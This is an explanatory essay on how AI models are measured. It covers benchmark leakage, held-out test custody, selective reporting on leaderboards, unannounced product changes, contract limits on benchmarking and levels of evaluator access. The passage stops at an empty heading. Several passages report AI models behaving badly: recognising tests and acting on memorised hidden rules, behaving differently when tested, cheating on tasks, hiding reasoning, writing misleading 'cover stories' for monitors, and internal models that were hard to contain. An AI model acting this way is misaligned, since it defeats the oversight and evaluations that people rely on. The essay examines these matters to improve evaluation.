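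In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues reported unusually direct evidence of leaked test questions in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They studied four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to be assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the input. After solving one programming problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the benchmark's next four problems in order, including the original's misspelling of "example".

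Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. The table shows leak rates for four of the benchmarks, which cover programming (HumanEval), school mathematics (GSM8K), elementary science (OpenBookQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

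| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | GPQA | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The final column probably understates its ability, because a model may be able to solve a memorised question without relying on memory. On GSM8K, marking the leaked questions wrong cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but the published figures imply that it got about 92% of the leaked questions right and about 86% of the others. The others may include questions that ERNIE had seen but did not reproduce exactly, so this six-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much the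 leak raised ERNIE's score either.

To measure the effect properly, the researcher has to control the leak in an experiment. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the task, so a model without that fact had a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, then compared the two copies on the same tasks. Across two models and two programming languages, having seen the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points.

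The gain was almost the same (3.2 to 10.3 points) when Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to their structure. Rewording a leaked question therefore does not remove the advantage of having seen it, and a model whose score holds up after rewording may still have seen the original. The effect may differ considerably in size on real benchmarks, because these tasks relied on arbitrary facts and the training repeated each one many times.

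### Goodhart's law

A benchmark can lose its value if its questions leak, or if a developer trains a model on many similar tasks without using the questions themselves. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in work on monetary policy. When people know which measure others will judge them by, they work to improve their score on it, and the measure becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to track. Schools that teach to the test are a familiar example.

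Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, argue that AI makes this problem worse. To teach to an exam, a teacher has to study it and redesign the lessons, and may be unwilling to. In AI development, benchmark results can feed directly into the reward that training maximises, so a model can adapt to the test without anyone working out how. They conclude that every measure decays under enough pressure, and that better benchmarks only delay this.

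Gasser and colleagues use Volkswagen as their main example of deliberate cheating. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Gasser and colleagues warn that an AI developer could do something similar, and that a model could also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In either case, keeping the questions secret would not be enough, because a model might recognise a test by its style.

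They say there is direct evidence that leading models can tell when somebody is evaluating them and for what purpose, but they give no figures. Qin and colleagues report figures on a related ability, from a replication of work by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker. Qin's team used Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an AI agent carries out tasks on a computer and test programs hidden from the agent then check the result. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

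While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When prompted to list its instructions, it did so in 34 of 66, compared with 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. These counts come from an automatic judge, which can make mistakes. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that the model kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a particular benchmark and act on what it remembers, but weaker evidence for the Volkswagen scenario, in which a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

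### Is decay inevitable?

Running a benchmark normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so Gasser and colleagues overstate how directly models adapt when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is going on. A model learns from the test only if its developer later trains on the questions, the results or similar tasks, and the developer can decide not to. HumanEval and GSM8K had both been public since 2021, yet removing leaked questions lowered the scores of the DeepSeek and Hy3 base models by less than two points on average.

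Some tests have no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom selected them from the list of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Models must prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof checker Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. The problems are public, so anyone can look for errors in them, and whether a proof is correct does not depend on who runs the test. Of the first five AI systems tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero.

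People and AI systems have since solved 17 of these problems, according to Epoch AI (2026), which runs the benchmark. Published solutions can end up in training data, so this test will become less useful over time too. But Epoch AI compares the date of each solution with the end of each model's training data, and as of October 29, 2026, none of the models it had tested could have learned a solution in training. The method suits only fields where a computer can check the answer, and a model's single attempt at a very hard problem shows little about how consistently it solves ordinary ones.

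A benchmark can also become useless because models have become good at what it measures. Specialists call it saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Gasser and colleagues rightly list sudden saturation as a warning sign, but it does not show that the earlier scores were misleading. Any fixed test will eventually stop distinguishing between the best models. How misleading its scores become before then depends largely on what developers train on and who can see the questions.

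The essay's remedies are useful even if decay is less certain than its authors think. One is to use several measures and report them separately. ERNIE had the highest average across 20 benchmarks before the correction, so averaging many tests does not protect against leaks in several of them. ERNIE reproduced 80% of GSM8K but nothing from MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. If scores are reported separately, a surprising gap between two such benchmarks would give an evaluator a reason to investigate.

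Gasser and colleagues also want every major evaluation framework to expire unless somebody shows that it still works. Under that rule, HumanEval would probably have lapsed years ago. But people could no longer compare new models with old ones on the same test, and replacements are getting harder to make. According to a summary of a May 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, makers of new reasoning tests should give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who still outperform the models.

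Gasser and colleagues' third proposal is a standing review of whether tests still measure what they should. Reviewers would look for contamination, top models with nearly identical scores, and benchmark gains that do not show up in real use. The last is hard to check at present because, as the essay notes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in March 2026 that monitoring of AI systems after release was still underdeveloped. Gasser and colleagues do not settle which institution should do the reviewing. A reviewer of a secret test would need access to its questions, which again raises the question of who should keep them.

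### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very hard mathematics problems, shows why the terms of custody matter. Epoch AI developed it with professional mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract allowed Epoch AI to test any model on these problems and publish the results, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

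Epoch AI asked for that permission before the November announcement, but received it only in time for OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model. It then named OpenAI as a partner without explaining that the company owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. It clarified this after a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to the matter. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, but many did not know. Most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

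OpenAI had run the o3 test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch AI took no part in it. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems and may well have kept that promise, but outsiders had no way to check. A developer can also benefit from access to a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose which version of a model to release.

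Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors and the public about funding and access from the start, and it withheld some problems and solutions from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from the access, they should have done better on the part that the company could see.

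| Part of FrontierMath | GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the held-out part |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% (237 problems) | 42% (53 problems) |
| Tier 4 | 25% (28 problems) | 55% (20 problems) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would produce. But the check is weak. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so only a gap of roughly 15 percentage points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI also had the text of those problems, so its staff could in principle have worked out the answers.

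FrontierMath is also the best evidence that secrecy can hide serious errors. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total rose after human review, and the version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which it has made 12 public. Most of the faulty problems had been in use for over a year, so the earlier scores, including those in the table, came from a seriously flawed test.

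Secrecy probably helped the errors go unnoticed, since few people could see the problems. But publication might not have exposed all the errors, because few mathematicians can check problems at this level and AI has only recently become good enough to help. The organisation that kept the test found the errors and published how many there were. A less open organisation could have corrected them without telling anyone, or never looked for them.

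In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that had defeated every model (QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. If that figure covers all 41 private problems in the corrected tier, the model failed only one, so it must have solved nearly all the problems held out from OpenAI. This was the most persuasive evidence the held-out problems had provided, but by then the test was no longer useful.

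### Who could keep a held-out test

In a held-out test, the keeper hides the questions from developers and the public. Several kinds of organisation could be the keeper, and each has a different weakness.

| Keeper | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google, for Humanity's First Exam | It can see the test that its own models take |
| Nonprofit | Epoch AI, for part of FrontierMath | A funder may obtain ownership or access |
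| Commercial evaluator | A benchmarking company with private questions | Its customers may include the developers it tests |
| Government institute | A state testing body, which may classify its questions | Outsiders may have no way to inspect the test |
| Split custody | OpenAI and Epoch AI, for FrontierMath | The held-out part may be too small to reveal an unfair advantage |

A developer is the least suitable keeper of a test that ranks its own models against others. It may act honestly, and OpenAI's model did beat Google's on Humanity's First Exam, but outsiders cannot rule out that a developer trained its model on the questions or picked the best of many versions it tested privately. A developer's secret tests are still useful for its own engineering, where it has little reason to fool itself.

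For the other keepers, the contract matters more than the type of organisation. Epoch AI is a nonprofit, but during the o3 episode, a company whose models it tested legally owned its test questions. A commercial evaluator that owned its questions outright and published its client list could have been more independent in that respect.

No keeper can hide a question entirely from the developer of a closed model, because running the test normally sends the question to the developer's servers. The developer has to promise not to store or train on it. The keeper can withhold the reference answers and marking rules, which makes the question less useful to the developer, although the developer could still pay experts to answer it.

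Regularly replacing the questions limits the damage. Singh names two benchmarks that do this, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which keep adding recent questions. A keeper could also publish each batch when retiring it, so that outsiders could find the errors and correct the old scores. Such corrections would come late, and the keeper would have to pay for new questions indefinitely. Batches also differ in difficulty, so some questions would have to appear in two successive batches to make the scores comparable.

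Combining these arrangements would avoid most of the problems seen with FrontierMath. The keeper would own the questions, and outside experts bound by confidentiality would check them before use. The keeper would publish who paid and who had access, hold back enough questions to detect any advantage from that access, and release each batch after use. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions in advance, to show later that it had not changed them. Funding is the weak point, because a funder who pays for hundreds of expert questions is likely to want something in return, as OpenAI did.

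### What a score can support

People can draw the wrong conclusion from even a well-kept test with no errors. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality, or construct, that its users want to know about. A test can measure arithmetic accuracy directly by setting sums, but it can measure constructs such as "reasoning" and "intelligence" only indirectly, through tasks that are supposed to require them.

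*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), proposes a three-step check. The reader decides whether the claim is about something directly measurable or a construct, states the claim exactly, and then asks whether the evidence supports it. Besides construct validity, the brief considers whether the test covers all the relevant cases, whether its results agree with an established standard and carry over to other settings, and what happens when people act on them.

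Their worked example is GPQA, which has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer 65% of them correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects. It gives less support to a claim about specialised science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. A claim about general reasoning goes well beyond the evidence and would require, among other things, a wider range of reasoning tasks and a comparison with established tests of reasoning.

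These ratings are subjective, as the brief acknowledges, and they assume that the model has not seen the questions. Qin and colleagues found that ERNIE could reproduce more than a third of GPQA, including the answers, so for that model even the narrowest claim is in doubt. A test can also fail to measure what it was meant to measure even if its questions never leak. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved one Tier 4 FrontierMath problem using a 2011 paper that the problem's author did not know about. The answer counted as correct, but the model had skipped much of the reasoning that the problem was designed to test. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, so whether this counts as a failure of the test depends on what the score is used to claim.

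The software around a model can matter just as much. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, recorded scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a setup called a Provider Adapter. OpenAI highlighted the higher score. Both scores can be accurate, but a buyer who plans to use other software cannot assume that the 99.9% applies.

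Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that governments require developers to state, before deploying a system in a critical field such as healthcare, which claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims. A regulator could check much of this reasoning without seeing the secret questions. For example, a high GPQA score would count as evidence about how well a model answers multiple-choice science questions, but a developer deploying the model in a hospital would need other tests to show that it gives safe advice about patients.

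## What stays unknown when developers measure their own models?

A well-designed test can still mislead people who see only some of its results. When measurement is private, the developer, or an organisation that depends on it, decides what to measure and what to publish. Outsiders have only the published results, their own experience of the developer's products and what its employees tell reporters.

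### The best of many scores

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and tests them all on 500 questions. By luck, some versions will score above 80% and others below. The typical size of this error, known as the standard error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore looks about 2.8 points better than it is. A reader who sees only its score of 82.8% cannot correct for the nine scores that the developer left out.

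Developers usually give every version the same questions, which makes the gain smaller. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and the winner's lead doesn't grow. If the versions' errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 1.4 points.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this kind of selection on the Arena leaderboard, using data on 2 million head-to-head votes that covered 243 models from 42 providers. Providers could enter unreleased versions under aliases, and the operator, then called LMArena, published scores only for models the public could use. Singh and colleagues found that from January to March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard, while Google had 10 and academic laboratories had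 none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision.

The size of the benefit is in dispute. Arena turns votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to give the simulated versions. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6%.

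By a rough calculation, the best of 50 equally good versions of a model would score about 14 points too high, because a rating has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the versions. LMArena considers choosing the best of many versions a benefit because it helps providers find their best models, but that defence works only if the provider then releases the version it tested.

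Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a benchmark and released another. Tsai, in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, quotes a report from The Verge that the entry was an "experimental chat version", which Meta disclosed only in fine print. The ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it, according to The Decoder. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

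Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so LMArena is right that chance can explain the difference. But a provider could have kept the higher-scoring copy and withdrawn the other. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

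Both sides had something at stake, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It did not dispute that the scores of unreleased versions stay private. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap how many versions a provider could test at once, for example at three. LMArena instead promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release if the provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label removes much of the statistical problem, but readers still do not learn how many versions the provider tried or how the others scored.

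Private testing also gives providers data. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions instead of one, their share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. A model trained mostly on such data won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without it. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 fixed questions, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Even so, volunteers write the prompts and cast the votes, and a few companies can use far more of the resulting data than everyone else.

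### Changes behind the same name

A published score describes a model at the time of the test. The developer can later change the model, its instructions or the software that runs it without changing the product's name. In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

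Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) records that Anthropic had acknowledged several of the problems and their dates by September 9. Anthropic gave its full account on September 17, 43 days after the first fault, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

Until then, users could compare bad answers. A Thai greeting in reply to an English question was good evidence that something was broken, but a general decline was much harder to prove. Suppose a customer ran a 500-question test before and after August 5, that Sonnet 4 normally got 80% right, and that every misrouted request produced a wrong answer. Accuracy would have fallen by 0.64 percentage points, but the difference between two such tests has a standard error of 2.5 points. Each test would have needed about 31,000 questions for the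 fall to equal two standard errors. In the worst hour, accuracy would have fallen by nearly 13 points, which a 500-question test would easily have detected. The real effect was probably smaller, because a misrouted request could still get a correct answer.

Anthropic's system also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their honest reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

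Anthropic also struggled to see the problem. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company was not hiding a measurement, because nobody had made one. Tracing the faults required both Anthropic's routing records and the bad answers users had received.

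A similar problem arose in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | What Anthropic's checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence and much less delay |
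| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Code reviews and automated tests missed it |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Weeks of testing showed no decline; a broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop |

Anthropic explained the first change in a dialog inside the product, but in its account it mentions no such notice for the other two. Some users had better evidence this time, because Claude Code saves files that record each session. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved* (2026). Records on that scale can show that a tool's behaviour has changed, but they are much less useful for finding out why, especially when three changes overlap and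 affect different users.

In its 2025 account, Anthropic said it does not reduce Claude's quality because of demand or server load, and in its 2026 account it said it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet on March 4 it knowingly chose a default setting that had scored slightly lower on intelligence in its own tests, in exchange for speed. This choice is consistent with those statements because it changed only the product's setting, not the model. To know whether the product has got worse, customers need measurements of the product itself, not just assurances about the model.

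Users of Google's Gemini had less evidence later that year. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports a poll in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters felt that Gemini had got worse in recent months. Excluding the 5.6% who did not use it, the share was just under 65%. Dissatisfied people may have been more likely to vote, and voters' expectations may also have risen. Outsiders can check for changes by sending a model the same prompts at regular intervals, but they have to start before users begin to complain.

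### Contracts that restrict testing

Some database companies used contracts to stop customers from publishing measurements. In 1982 David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, tested the speed of several databases, and Oracle's did badly. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) quotes DeWitt as recalling that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called DeWitt's department head and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university didn't fire him, but Oracle and other vendors began to forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission.

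These terms became known as DeWitt clauses. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) lists Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase among the companies that used them. Dyck argued that the clauses made product flaws harder to find and fix. Databricks announced the end of its own clause in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), and Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database* reports that Snowflake made a similar change. Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* reports that Oracle still forbids benchmarking.

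A few AI companies have similar restrictions. In June 2025, xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses forbade customers to use tools to "benchmark any Services". The general restrictions in the October 2026 version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), do not mention benchmarks, but they require customers to follow a separate acceptable use policy that the company may update. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026), the terms of Luma AI, which makes video generators, forbid customers to publish benchmarks. ConductAtlas (2026) also reports that Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, bans competitive benchmarking.

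Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not ban benchmarking or publishing the results, although they forbid customers to build competing products or reverse engineer the service. They make customers responsible for judging whether Claude's answers suit their purpose, and do not guarantee that the answers are accurate. Business customers are therefore free to measure Claude's reliability, and they bear much of the risk if they don't.

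Terms of service can also hinder testers in less obvious ways. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers have to try to do this to test whether the safeguards work. SpaceXSI's terms also treat non-public test features as confidential information, so a customer with early access may be unable to publish what it finds.

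Many of these terms may not hold up in court. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, ask whether AI companies' terms are meaningful, given how often users break them. PPC Land's *Legal experts warn AI terms of service may prove unenforceable in court* summarises their view that companies would have significant difficulty enforcing the terms. But a company can enforce its terms without going to court, and an evaluator who loses access halfway through a test can't finish it. SpaceXSI may block particular inputs without notice if it reasonably suspects a violation, and Anthropic may suspend customers who break its usage rules.

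Companies can also add restrictions later. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found that the great majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. Anthropic's commercial terms promise 30 days' notice of most changes. Newman and Sawicki did not study benchmarking clauses, so their results don't show how common those are. Contracts appear to be a minor obstacle to measuring how well Claude answers ordinary questions. They matter more for tests of safeguards, early versions and the products of companies that have adopted benchmarking bans.

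### Models that outsiders never use

When a developer keeps a model for its own staff, there are no public votes, customer tests or user complaints to compare with what the company says about it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Mills also reports that some models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

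The sources also described advanced models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills gives no failure rates and does not name the models or describe the tests. Employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues and may have seen only some of the evidence in their jobs. But more than two dozen people are hard to dismiss as a few malcontents, and the companies did not deny the central claim in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

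Outsiders do hear about some of these models' successes. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Such results show what the models can do at their best, but they are weak evidence of reliability because, as on Arena, the public does not know how many attempts were made.

Unreleased models can also affect people outside the company. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to such models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. People who could be harmed have an interest in knowing how well a company controls its internal models, even if they aren't its customers.

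### The case for company custody

Developers have good reasons to control much of the measurement of their models. But a reason to withhold test questions, tools or details of how a model works may not justify withholding the results.

The strongest practical argument for having developers measure their own models is expertise. An outsider probably could not have traced the fault that made Claude discard its most probable tokens. Claude's calculations run across tens of chips, and the fault came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic worked with the compiler's own engineers to fix it. This is a good reason for the developer to investigate, but not for it to hide the method or the result. Anthropic's expertise also did not make its evaluations sensitive enough to detect the decline in quality.

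A developer may test dozens of versions of a model before a release, most of which no customer will ever use. Publishing each result immediately would slow the work and reveal the developer's plans, which can justify a delay. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has such legitimate uses. Once the model is on sale, the developer could publish the number of versions it tested, along with the score of the one it chose, with almost no downside.

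Trade secrecy is a much better reason to withhold methods than results. Details of how a company trains a model could help a rival build a similar one. The model's error rate on medical questions would help the rival's sales staff, but it would not help its engineers copy the model. Token probabilities are an exception, because a rival can use these measurements to train a copy. Even methods are sometimes safe to publish. Anthropic's 2026 account, for example, included the exact wording of the instruction that had made Claude Code worse.

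Sellers can also object that outsiders test their products badly. In *Transparency in benchmarking*, Dicken concedes that no benchmark can predict exactly how a database will perform for a particular customer, since performance depends on workload and configuration. His company, PlanetScale, still dropped its DeWitt clause, a contract term that restricts customers from publishing benchmarks. A seller can answer a bad test by publishing a better one with all its settings, but others can repeat that test only if the contract allows it.

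Protecting users' privacy requires keeping individual conversations secret, but seldom totals. Anthropic could report that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in one hour without revealing what anyone had asked. But the rules that protected users' privacy also kept Anthropic's engineers from seeing some of the examples they needed. Users can supply such examples by choosing to send in bad answers, as many did in both incidents.

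Of these reasons, only danger can justify withholding a result for long. Publishing the prompts that get a model to carry out a cyberattack would help attackers directly. Even without the prompts, attackers who learned that a certain public model can do this would know which model to use, so the developer may need time to fix the problem before publishing. Few reliability results are this dangerous. Nobody can do much harm by knowing how often a model gets drug doses wrong or invents citations, and patients and readers are safer knowing it.

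A developer has an incentive to define danger broadly, because it can then call a result dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits before safety. Someone outside the company therefore needs to be able to check the developer's judgement that a result is too dangerous to publish. That person has to see the result, even if the developer can redact parts of the report that follows.

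## How much must outside evaluators see, and may they publish?

Evaluators can check a developer's claims only if they can see the evidence for them. Anyone with an account can test how often a chatbot gets drug doses wrong, but they can't see how many versions the developer tested before choosing that one, or whether the developer's staff can control a model they have not released. To learn such things, evaluators sign agreements with the developer, which also determine how much they may publish.

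### Levels of access

A report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, distinguishes three levels of access to a model (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). An evaluator with black-box access sends the model questions and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token scores or activations. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents. The table adds the company's own records and staff as a fourth level.

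| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product (black-box) | Answers | How often this version errs on the evaluator's questions | How the developer trained it, and how unreleased versions behave |
| Deeper API (grey-box) | Token scores, some activations, sometimes raw reasoning | Whether these signals warn of errors or cheating | Whether training taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning |
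| Model internals (white-box) | Weights, training data, development documents | Whether test questions leaked into training, and what the developer rewarded | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Records and staff | Logs, internal results, decisions, interviews | Whether the company does what it claims to do | Whether the records are complete |

The lowest level of access is enough to answer many questions about reliability. If a model gets 3% of drug questions wrong, reading its weights will not change that figure. Humanity's First Exam found large differences in consistency using only the models' answers. For tests like these, outsiders mainly need money for good questions and expert markers.

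Deeper access matters when a model's answers could mislead. A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model was trying. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, got deeper access to GPT-5 from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though that added confidence depended on OpenAI's answers being true.

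Outside evaluators used to test mainly a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and the hack of Hugging Face arose well before the final version. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Third, a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research therefore wants embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

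Apollo Research has since become one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. However, its point about procedures has independent support. METR lists two exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found through the public product, because customers never use those systems. The point about test recognition is harder to settle by embedding evaluators, who still need a method for detecting such recognition from a model's activations.

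### The AI Assurance Levels

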